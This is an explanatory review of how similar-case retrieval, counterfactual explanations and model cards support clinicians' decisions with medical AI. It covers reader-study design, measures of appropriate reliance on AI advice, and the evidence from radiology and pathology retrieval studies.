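# Similar cases, counterfactual explanations and model cards: which aids help clinicians decide well with AI?

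## What are the three aids, and how is their help measured?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, sort patients by urgency and estimate the risk of disease. Such a system typically returns a prediction, sometimes with a confidence score, and leaves the decision to a clinician. A prediction with no explanation, or bare AI answer, gives the clinician little to check, so researchers and developers have proposed decision-support aids to show beside it or in its place. One familiar aid is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction. Similar-case retrieval, counterfactual explanations and model cards are less familiar and work differently. Clinicians may like an aid, understand it or make better decisions with it, and any one of these can happen without the others.

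### One scan, three aids

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old former smoker has a nine-millimetre nodule on her chest CT. An AI system reads the scan and outputs "malignant, 78%". Her clinician must choose between a biopsy, which can collapse a lung, and a repeat scan in three months.

Similar-case retrieval would take four nodules from a store of past cases with known diagnoses and show them next to hers. Three proved to be cancer and one was a scar from an old infection. For images, this is called content-based image retrieval (CBIR). The clinician can compare the pictures and may conclude that this nodule looks more like the scar. The diagnoses come from real patients and do not depend on the AI's prediction, although software chose which patients to show.

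A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model would give a different answer. Here it could be the same CT slice with the nodule's spiky edge smoothed out, now labelled "benign". For a model that works from a table of measurements, it could be a sentence such as "At six millimetres, with everything else unchanged, the prediction would have been benign." The clinician learns from this that the edge or the size matters to the model, but the patient's disease may follow other rules.

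A model card is a short structured document on a model's purpose, training data, measured performance and limits, and it would be the same for every patient. The card for this system might record that the developers trained it on scans from three city hospitals, that it misses more cancers among very small nodules, and that nobody has tested it on people with previous lung surgery. Clinicians would usually read the card before they start using the system, so it helps with this patient only if they remember it when assessing her. For example, the 78% deserves less weight if she has already had part of a lung removed.

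### What counts as help

Researchers usually test an aid in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge the same kind of cases with and without it. The most obvious outcome is diagnostic accuracy, the share of cases that readers get right. Radiologists often split it into sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the reader identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the reader clears), because a missed cancer and a needless biopsy cause different harms. Researchers always measure accuracy against a reference standard, which varies between studies. Among the studies in the review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, twelve used a group's consensus, one used a single senior reader's judgment, and others used tissue samples and the diagnoses that doctors had made at the time.

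Time per case matters because an aid that takes a minute to study adds that minute to every scan, and its benefit has to justify the extra time. A model card only needs to be read once. Confidence, as an outcome, is the reader's own belief that a particular decision is correct, and it can rise without any gain in accuracy. It is separate from the confidence score that an AI system shows beside its answer.

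Researchers have often used "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define trust as a subjective attitude to a whole system that develops over time, and reliance as the behaviour of following or overriding its recommendations. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study with professional sleep scorers, cites earlier work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians voiced scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. What clinicians say they want from AI is no better a guide to how they rely on it. When Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in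 AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

Relying more on AI is good only when its advice is good. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues therefore ask whether people show appropriate reliance, which means relying on correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

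Several common measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. The switch fraction records how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice records how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that both describe how much people rely on the AI, and that researchers have to look at good and bad advice separately to learn whether that reliance is appropriate. An experiment in which the AI never errs can reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance.

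If a clinician and an AI both call a cancer benign, the clinician may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently. Many experiments distinguish these cases by asking for one answer before the advice and another after it. Researchers can then count how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right resisted wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so the most careful measures of reliance have mostly not been tried on specialists doing their own work.

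### Which comparison isolates the aid

A study can test readers with no AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the same answer plus an aid. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the answer contributes, and only comparing the last two shows what the aid adds. If radiologists do better with the answer and four similar cases than with no AI, the whole gain could come from the answer.

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on classification tasks from 27 articles, covering many fields besides medicine (XAI is short for explainable AI). AI support with explanations improved task performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with AI support without explanations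 (0.01 to 0.16). The two estimates come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, but the difference is still large. Even 0.09 may be an overestimate, because in the experiments with a low risk of bias the figure was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some experiments run all three conditions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) did so with a two-choice task built on real-world data. The AI's predictions tended to help participants, but explaining them brought no specific further improvement. Without the condition that showed only the AI's answer, readers might have credited the explanations with the improvement.

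The equivalent test for a model card keeps the AI system and its answers the same and varies only whether the clinician has read the card.

### How practice can pass for benefit

In a between-reader design, researchers assign different clinicians to different conditions, ideally at random. Each clinician works in only one condition, so nothing they learn there can carry over to another. But clinicians differ a good deal in skill, and with ten radiologists per condition, chance differences in skill between the groups can obscure a modest effect.

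A within-reader design has each clinician work both with and without the aid. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, for example, seven radiologists acted as their own controls over two rounds of reading. Differences in skill between readers therefore have little effect on the comparison, which is a great advantage when specialists are scarce. But the readers may remember the cases or get better at the task.

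Before-and-after studies are the most prone to this problem, because all the unaided readings come first. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, readers reviewed videos from a camera that the patient swallows in the standard way, then reread them in random order with AI software a few weeks to months later. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, three radiologists looked for tears in the aorta, first unaided and then, a month later, aided. In the aided phase, the software also moved suspected cases to the top of the worklist, so both the aid and the order of cases changed between phases.

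The gap between sessions, called a washout period, lets readers' memory of particular images fade, and shuffling the cases also helps. Neither removes the effect of general practice, because by the second session readers know the viewing software and have a sense of how often disease appears in the set. If this familiarity alone raised accuracy by three percentage points, the AI's measured effect in a before-and-after study would include all three, along with any speed gained from practice.

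A crossover with balanced order avoids this. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, each of 16 readers received 30 prostate scan cases, split into two groups of 15. In the first session they read one group with AI and the other without, and four weeks later they swapped. Each condition therefore had the same number of readings from each session, so a practice boost of equal size in both conditions would cancel out. In each session of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers similarly read one set of cases with AI and the other without it.

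Even in a balanced study, a reader who learns from retrieved cases what an early cancer looks like will use that knowledge in her unaided readings, and the study will understate the aid's value. This carryover is one reason Haag excluded experiments that exposed the same people to several kinds of support. Carryover is hardest to avoid with a model card, because clinicians cannot unread it. The natural test is therefore to give the card to one randomly chosen group of clinicians and not to another.

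Researchers sometimes choose a fixed order. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, always starting without AI so that no AI result could influence the unaided readings. This also meant that the radiologists had the least practice when they read unaided. The cancer-radiology review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found washout periods ranging from one week to six months, but four studies reported no precaution against re-reading bias. Another four had no washout and let readers revise their first answers after seeing the AI's. Improvement in those four could be partly due to looking at the images a second time.

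### Equal accuracy, different reliance

A well-designed study with the right comparison can still mislead if it reports only overall accuracy. Suppose an AI system classifies 100 lung nodules as benign or malignant and gets 80 right. One group of readers sees only the system's answers, and a comparable group sees the same answers with a persuasive aid.

| | Bare AI answer | Answer plus persuasive aid |
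|---|---|---|
| Readers correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Readers correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Readers correct overall | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 16 |
| Right advice rejected | 8 | 4 |

The aid makes no difference to overall accuracy. Readers with the aid follow 16 of the 20 wrong answers, against 12 without it, but they also follow four more of the right answers, which offsets the extra errors. According to an identity that Schoeffer and colleagues set out for decisions with two options, final accuracy equals correct adherence plus correct overriding. Here that is 72 + 8 without the aid and 76 + 4 with it, or 80 in both cases.

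Their framework also gives the accuracy to expect from someone who follows the AI as often but cannot tell good advice from bad. This is *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*), where *A* is the share of recommendations the reader follows and *p* is the AI's accuracy. Readers of the bare answer follow 84 of the 100 recommendations. Following 84 at random would make them right 70.4% of the time, so their own judgement adds 9.6 points. With the aid, they follow 92. Following 92 at random would make them right 75.2% of the time, so their judgement adds only 4.8 points, half as much.

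The tie at 80% depends on how accurate this AI happens to be. At a hospital where it was right in only 60 of 100 cases, readers with the same habits would be right 70% of the time with the bare answer and 65% with the aid. Where it was right in 90, they would be right 85% of the time with the bare answer and 87.5% with the aid. Real readers may adjust as they notice errors, so these figures are only a guide. But because overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, a study should report results separately for right and wrong advice, and the share of AI errors in the test set matters. The chest X-ray pilot, for instance, planted 12 errors among its 90 cases, and its overall accuracy figures depend on that mix.

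### What studies of medical explanations usually measure

Few studies in medicine look at reliance this closely. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies, found by searching five databases in May 2024. It included only studies with a working AI model and computer-generated explanations. The studies most often measured understanding (33 studies) and trust (about 30). Fewer measured how well users did the task (23), users' confidence (22) or speed (12).

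Only two studies measured reliance, but the review defines it narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. It classes changes of mind under "explanation power", the capacity of an explanation to make a user accept the prediction. Six studies measured how far users' own predictions shifted after they saw an explanation, and four others looked at agreement with the system or at changes in how users saw its outputs. So researchers do record whether clinicians move towards the AI, but this measure counts such a shift as a success even when the AI is wrong. The persuasive aid in the example above would score well on it.

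Much of the evidence on understanding is also weaker than it sounds. Seventeen studies relied solely on users' own reports of their understanding, and only two used questionnaires to test users' mental picture of the model. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, according to the review.

The review also found few studies of the three aids. Fifty-eight of the 82 studies showed which input features had influenced the prediction, as heatmaps do. Example-based explanations, which include similar cases, appeared in 14 studies and counterfactual explanations in 8, usually combined with something else, so their separate effects are hard to isolate. The review did not include model cards among the types of explanation it coded. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions.

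## How does a system find similar cases?

Hospitals store their scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which also sends them to the clinician's screen. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the gap* that radiologists search these archives using keywords from written reports, which are often incomplete and may omit important details of the image. A retrieval system searches with the image itself.

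### From a scan to its nearest neighbours

The clinician first chooses the query, which may be a whole image or a region she marks. For a lung nodule, a marked region keeps the ribs and heart from influencing the search, while a disease that affects both lungs is better matched on the whole scan. *NeuroCBIR* (Nieto-del-Amor, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets users search brain MRI scans with the whole brain or with any of 103 regions.

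Software then converts the query into an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a case. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, used a neural network that turned each magnified photograph of a skin lesion into 2,048 numbers. Together the numbers describe the visual elements of the image, but usually nobody knows what any single number means. Developers can also build the list from ordinary measurements. Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, described each chest CT by the extent of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), the size of the damaged areas, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small blood vessels near the lung surface.

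Next, the system measures how close the query's embedding *q* is to the embedding *s* of each stored case. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats both embeddings as arrows and depends only on the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*q* · *s*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*s*‖)

Here *q* · *s* is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in *q* and *s*, and ‖*q*‖ is the length of the arrow *q*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

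Suppose that the embedding of the 61-year-old's lung nodule has only two numbers, (4, 3), and that the store holds only four cases.

| Stored case | Embedding | Confirmed diagnosis | Cosine similarity to the query | Straight-line distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 6) | Scar | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| B | (3, 4) | Cancer | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| C | (5, 0) | Cancer | 0.80 | 3.16 |
| D | (0, 5) | Benign growth | 0.60 | 4.47 |

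For case B, the products add up to 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Case A ranks first because its arrow points in the same direction as the query's. But its arrow is twice as long as the query's, so case A would rank last by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which *Deep Learning for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval* (Lien, 2026) uses for brain tumours. The two measures give the same ranking if developers first scale all embeddings to the same length.

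Finally, the system shows the nearest cases with their diagnoses. Lien's system returns the ten most similar images, and the clinician can open the full scan behind any of them. The search takes almost no time because the system has computed the stored embeddings in advance. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues' system took about 18.7 seconds on an ordinary processor to compute the embedding of a new brain scan and less than a hundredth of a second to search for its neighbours.

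### Searching every case, or only the predicted label

The most important design choice is which stored cases the system may return. Suppose the AI predicts "malignant" for the nodule and the screen has room for two cases. An unrestricted search returns A, a scar, and B, a cancer. If the search is limited to cases with the predicted label, the clinician sees B and C, both cancers, but not A, the closest match.

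Under restricted retrieval, she would see two cancers whether or not the AI was right, so she can't use their diagnoses to judge whether to believe it. She can still judge how closely the pictures resemble her patient's, and a poor resemblance might make her doubt the prediction. But if she doesn't know about the restriction, she may take two confirmed cancers as independent support for the AI's answer and rely on it too much. Restricted retrieval is better suited to showing what cases with the AI's label usually look like, and one dermatology experiment on explanations used it. Another option is to show the nearest cases from each plausible diagnosis side by side. This lets the clinician compare the diagnoses, but doesn't show how common each one is among the nearest cases overall.

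Unrestricted results can contradict the AI, but they are not fully independent of it. Tschandl and colleagues took their embeddings from the deepest feature layer of the network that made the diagnosis. Lien trained the network to place images of the same tumour type close together and different types far apart. If such a network misclassifies a scar as cancer, it has probably also placed the scar near stored images of cancers. Retrieval is more likely to expose an error when the embeddings come from a different model or from direct measurements.

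Unrestricted retrieval can also return diagnoses that the classifier never learned. When Tschandl and colleagues took networks trained on three diagnoses and tested them on a dataset with eight, retrieval roughly doubled the networks' mean average precision, a score for how well they ranked lesions by diagnosis (from 0.184 to 0.368 for one network and from 0.198 to 0.403 for another). The classifier had no output for the additional diagnoses, but retrieval could find labelled examples of them in the store.

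### How researchers test retrieval

Researchers generally count a retrieved image as relevant if it has the same label as the query, according to *A Semantically-Aware Relevance Measure for Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2025). The paper instead proposes a graded score based on how closely the medical concepts in two images are related, so that a slightly wrong match would score higher than a badly wrong one.

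In 2018, Tschandl and colleagues used labels to compare retrieval with a classifier. They took the share of retrieved images with a given diagnosis as the probability of that diagnosis, so if four of five were melanomas, the query image's probability of melanoma was 0.8. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On three datasets, retrieving 16 images gave AUCs of 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852, close to the 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847 from the network's own probabilities. With only two images, the AUC on the largest dataset fell to 0.791.

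A busy clinician is more likely to look at a few images than at 16, and would compare them by eye as well as count their labels. The study included no clinicians, so it could not test the paper's suggestion that retrieval may help them more than a classifier's output. A company that offers a visual search tool for clinicians funded the work.

Lien's brain tumour system did well on the label test. The data included 15,873 MRI images from 658 patients at one Taipei hospital, in seven categories: five tumour types, normal brains, and slices with no visible tumour from patients who had one. On average, 94.08% of the first ten images retrieved belonged to the query's category. Mean average precision, which covers the whole ranking, was 89.16%.

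This test is lenient, though, because a small tumour at the front of the brain counts as a perfect match for a large one of the same type at the back. The store also held about 24 images per patient, so ten correct results could be neighbouring slices from one or two people. Lien did not measure clinicians' decisions, and presents the system as a way to compare cases more efficiently rather than as a direct improvement to diagnostic accuracy.

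Scores from different systems are hard to compare because they depend on the number of categories and on what counts as a match. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues summarise earlier work in which 97.7% of one system's first ten results were correct on a brain tumour dataset, compared with 58.3% for another system tested on 161 conditions. They mainly tested their own system on whether a query retrieved other scans of the same person. Mean average precision over the first five results was at least 98.4%, so the embeddings capture individual anatomy very well, but clinicians usually want scans of other people with the same disease.

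Choe and colleagues asked radiologists to judge the scans their system retrieved. The system searched 600 chest CTs from patients with obstructive lung disease. The queries were 50 follow-up scans, taken about three years after the first, on which a radiologist had seen no significant change. The patient's own earlier scan appeared among the first five results for 33 or 34 of the 50 queries (the paper gives both figures). Two other radiologists, who did not know the system's ranking, rated each retrieved scan's similarity to the query on a five-point scale. Of all the ratings, 64.8% were 4 or 5, but the share was 53.2% for one radiologist and 76.4% for the other. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.52 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

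These ratings probably overstate the system's performance a little, because about two-thirds of the result lists included the patient's own unchanged scan. The radiologists also graded much the same features the system had measured, and they did not rate randomly chosen scans for comparison. The study supports the claim that the system finds scans with similar emphysema and airways. Choe and colleagues did not test whether seeing these scans changes a diagnosis or treatment, and they had no data on how the patients whose scans were stored had responded to treatment.

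A more recent study, *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason for confidence. It tested foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. Two radiologists looked at a reference chest X-ray and chose which of two others was clinically more similar to it. No model matched their choices significantly more often than chance.

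Different models can also find different neighbours. When two public models each picked an image's ten nearest neighbours from a set of 2,500 chest X-rays, the two lists had fewer than one image in common on average. A hospital that replaced its model could therefore get almost entirely different "similar cases" for the same patient. The new cases need not be worse, since a large store may hold many equally suitable ones. Models that find different neighbours can still carry much the same diagnostic information, as classifiers of chest findings kept 98.7% of their AUC when the researchers transferred them from one model to another.

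### When the nearest cases mislead

Images of different diseases can look alike. In Tschandl and colleagues' data, average cosine similarity was only slightly higher between images with the same diagnosis (0.667) than between images with different diagnoses (0.601). In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), a search with a slide of ductal breast cancer returned four ductal cancers and one lobular cancer, a different subtype. Images may also look alike for reasons that have little to do with the disease. Lien notes that two brain slices taken at the same height can score as highly similar because the surrounding anatomy matches, even if the tumours do not.

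Marking a region reduces the influence of the background, but what counts as "similar" still depends on the clinician's task. Spada and colleagues observe that a radiologist making a diagnosis needs lesions with the same form, while one monitoring treatment needs patients whose lesions changed in the same way. Current systems combine these kinds of similarity into a single distance, and none lets the clinician choose between them for a search.

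Rare diseases are also a problem, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns something, however distant, unless developers set a minimum similarity. If the patient's disease is missing from the store, every result will show a wrong diagnosis. Even a disease with three stored cases can supply at most three of 16 votes. Tests often leave this problem out. Tschandl and colleagues, for example, excluded diagnoses with fewer than 150 examples from their largest dataset. They also warn that specialist centres may not photograph common harmless conditions, because experts find the diagnosis obvious, so a store can lack everyday cases too.

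Scanners and laboratory methods leave traces in an image, and a model can match images by these traces instead of by meaningful similarity. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) measured this with slides of stomach tissue. A classifier that used only each slide's 15 nearest neighbours identified the hospital it came from with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. Subtracting each hospital's average embedding lowered the accuracy to 70.9%, still well above guessing. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used a similar nearest-neighbour test and found the same weakness. If one hospital contributes mostly cancers to a shared store, a new slide from that hospital may retrieve cancers because of its stain or scanner. A test at a single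 hospital, such as Lien's, cannot detect this problem.

The diagnosis attached to a stored case can also be wrong. Spada and colleagues want every stored diagnosis to be based on tissue, microbiology, genetic tests or another accepted standard, with documented follow-up, because otherwise even a very similar image can mislead. Some retrievable images in Tschandl and colleagues' largest dataset did not meet that standard, as they had only an expert's rating and no pathology result. If 5% of stored diagnoses were wrong and the errors were independent, a clinician who saw four cases would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one wrong diagnosis. In practice, errors probably cluster in the cases that are hardest to tell apart, where clinicians are also most likely to seek help.

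### What keeps retrieval out of hospitals

Spada and colleagues found no commercial image retrieval system for clinical radiology, only a few academic prototypes. By contrast, they cite a survey in which 48% of European radiologists reported using AI, mainly for detection, classification and reporting. Search tools for pathology slides are more advanced than those for radiology, but none is widely used for diagnosis.

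Connecting retrieval to a PACS is technically possible. Lien linked the brain tumour system to an open-source image server and viewer, so that users can search from the image on the screen. On a computer with a consumer graphics card, the average response took 0.27 seconds for one user, but 13.6 seconds for 64 simultaneous users and 25.7 seconds for 128. Lien considers such delays incompatible with real-time clinical work. More powerful hardware would presumably shorten them, although three-dimensional scans and frequent model updates require more computation.

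The store itself is harder to build, because someone has to verify the diagnoses, and a system that works across hospitals has to handle different scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. Hospitals must also protect the people in the store, because a retrieval system shows real patients' scans. Spada and colleagues warn that a rare finding or unusual anatomy could identify someone even after the hospital has removed the name. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues have matched scans of the same person, so anyone with one brain scan of a patient and access to such a store might find that patient's other scans. Removing acquisition dates gives some protection but makes it harder to search for patients whose disease developed similarly over time.

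Spada and colleagues argue that the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's AI Act mainly suit tools with a yes-or-no output, which leaves it unclear how they apply to a ranked list of past patients. Developers also lack a shared measure of relevance for showing that one system retrieves better cases than another. The roadmap in *Mind the gap* therefore starts with verified datasets from several hospitals and agreed measures, followed by large prospective studies with radiologists.

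## Do similar cases make readers more accurate or faster?

Matching labels do not show whether retrieved cases help a radiologist, who may misread or ignore well-matched cases, or already know the answer. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (2025) nevertheless used matching labels to assess "clinical usefulness".

Six reader studies in radiology and one in pathology have tested retrieval of similar cases as a reference source, much like a textbook, with no separate AI diagnosis on the screen. Five of the six radiology studies used chest CTs, mainly of interstitial lung disease, a large group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs and often look alike. The studies suggest that retrieval makes readers somewhat more accurate when the disease is unfamiliar, but the evidence that it makes them faster is much weaker.

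### Thirty-six radiologists and the eye socket

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest and best-designed of these studies. Lesions in the eye socket (the orbit) are rare, and 28 of the 36 participating radiologists, all at the Charité hospital in Berlin, had little or no experience of reading them on MRI. Each radiologist read eight cases, four with the retrieval tool available and four without. Half had the tool for their first four cases and half for their last four, so practice should have affected both conditions about equally. Three radiologists read each of the 48 cases with the tool, and three read it without.

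One click in the image viewer opened a list of diseases, ranked by how closely their stored cases resembled the slice on the screen. With or without the tool, the radiologists could also use Google, the online case collection Radiopaedia and other references, so the study compared retrieval with what radiologists already do when they are unsure. A specialist who did not know which readings had involved the tool marked a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment, which is closer to a clinical decision than an exact match of labels.

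The radiologists got 91 of 144 readings right (63.2%) without the tool and 106 of 144 (73.6%) with it. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty (p = 0.049). The true gain could easily be much smaller than ten percentage points, or larger. Mean time per case was almost the same, at 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it.

Rumberger and colleagues focused more on another analysis, which grouped the readings by the references the radiologists actually used. The figures in the row for readings without any reference are derived from the study's totals.

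| References used | Readings | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 80% | about 80 seconds |
| Usual references only | 102 | 55.9% | 334 seconds |
| Retrieval only | 102 | 70.6% | 236 seconds |
| Retrieval and usual references | 30 | 83.3% | 396 seconds |

Retrieval appears to save 98 seconds per case, but the radiologists chose when to look something up, and having the tool changed how often they did. Without it, they used no reference in 43 of 144 readings, generally because they recognised the disease at once. With it, they used no reference in only 11, so they evidently checked many easy cases too when a search took one click. Those quick readings count as "retrieval only" with the tool and as "none" without it, so the "usual references only" row has a harder mix of cases. This sorting probably accounts for much of the 98 seconds and some of the difference in accuracy.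 The 30 readings that used both sources have a similar problem, because radiologists who consult two sources may be more careful or may have more trouble with the case.

Comparing readings by whether the tool was available avoids the sorting, and the result still favours the tool. With the tool available, the radiologists consulted a reference in 92% of readings rather than 70%, made fewer mistakes and took no longer overall.

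### Optional and mandatory searches in lung CT

*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) was a much smaller test of a commercial tool, Similar Patient Search from Siemens Healthineers. Two radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read 28 scans in two sets of 14. They read each set twice and could use other references throughout. The sessions ran in the order shown, with six weeks between A and C.

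| Session | Scans | Retrieval | Correct diagnoses | Median time reading the scan | Median time searching | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set 1 | Not available | 10 of 28 | 104 s | 31 s | 166 s |
| B | Set 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 | 88.5 s | 55.5 s | 159 s |
| C | Set 1 | Mandatory | 13 of 28 | 54 s | 81 s | 145 s |
| D | Set 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 | 70 s | 31.5 s | 102.5 s |

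Only sessions A and C compare the same patients with and without the tool. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 46.4%, or three more correct readings. All three came from one resident, who went from 5 correct scans to 8, while the other had 5 correct both times. The study's abstract reports a larger improvement, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the second figure comes from session D, which used different patients and left the tool optional. Even that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302).

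Accuracy was higher with optional use than with mandatory use, but by only two readings in 28 and on different patients, so this doesn't show that mandatory searching harms diagnosis. When use was optional, the residents used the tool for 18 of 28 readings in session B and 15 of 28 in session D, and judged it relevant to their decision in 61% and 67% of those uses. When use was mandatory, they judged it relevant in only 39%. Radiologists seem to have some sense of when a search is worthwhile, which is a reason to offer retrieval on request rather than open it for every scan.

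Mandatory use did not make the residents highly confident more often, either. They expressed high confidence in 9 of 28 diagnoses in both A and C, although low-confidence diagnoses fell from 13 to 8.

### The earlier studies

Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, reported the largest gains in accuracy. Three final-year medical students and three residents read 50 lung CTs with no reference material, then read them again two months later with the Siemens tool. They could name up to three diseases per scan, and their answer counted as correct if any of the three was right. The students' accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% and the residents' from 60.7% to 93.3%. The study did not measure reading time.

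In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), eight readers diagnosed 80 test cases twice, two weeks apart, first without retrieval and then with the three most similar scans. The readers ranged from thoracic specialists to physicians from outside radiology, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Accuracy rose from 46.1% (95% confidence interval 37.1 to 55.3) to 60.9% (51.8 to 69.3). Agreement between readers also rose, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.47.

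In one example, all three retrieved scans showed non-specific interstitial pneumonia, which was also the patient's diagnosis. Four readers who had been wrong in the first session were right in the second. Three matching diagnoses can influence readers much as an AI diagnosis would, although the software never states one.

Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs*, tried to imitate routine work. Four residents and four fully trained radiologists each read 27 scans without retrieval and 27 different scans with it, and could consult any other source in both phases. Reading time fell by 31.3% with retrieval. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

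Those accuracy figures cover only the readings in which the radiologists looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy was 44.9% without the tool and 46.7% with it. Accuracy also rose in the readings without a look-up, from 52.9% to 58.3%, so both groups improved far more than the total did. The likely reason is the same sorting as in the orbital study. The radiologists looked something up in 95 of 216 readings before they had the tool and in 154 of 214 afterwards. The additional look-ups were probably for cases of middling difficulty, easier than those the radiologists had always looked up but harder than those they still diagnosed unaided. Moving such cases from one group to the other raises the average accuracy of both groups, even if the radiologists don't diagnose any case more accurately.

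In Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023), *AI co-pilot*, five residents in their first three years of training read 50 scans of rare and complex lung diseases twice, first without reference material and then, at least three months later, with a prototype of the Siemens tool. As in Pogarell's study, they could name up to three diseases per scan. On average, they included the right one for about 9 of the 50 scans without the tool and about 17 with it. Their mean time rose from 205 to 251 seconds.

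*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* reports a similar trial of retrieval in pathology. Four pathologists first made diagnoses alone and later saw the five most similar slides. Their mean accuracy on one of two tasks rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The gains were largest in grading liver cancer, but one pathologist became slightly less accurate on the other task.

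### Why the gains range from 2 points to 55

The radiology results look less erratic when grouped by what the readers could consult without the tool. For Choe's study, this grouping relies on the description by Rumberger and colleagues, who count it among the studies that compared retrieval with the usual references.

| Study | Readers | Usual references allowed without the tool | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Gain in percentage points |
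|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists and residents | Yes | 44.9% | 46.7% | 1.8 |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists and residents | Yes | 63.2% | 73.6% | 10.4 |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | Yes | 35.7% | 46.4% | 10.7 |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 physicians, mixed experience | Yes | 46.1% | 60.9% | 14.8 |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | No | 18.4% | 33.6% | 15.2 |
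| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | No | 60.7% | 93.3% | 32.6 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | No | 30.0% | 85.3% | 55.3 |

The three largest gains come from the two studies in which readers at first had nothing to consult. A student who has never seen a rare lung disease can only guess its name, so almost any reference book would help her. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the tool improves accuracy more than well-written books would.

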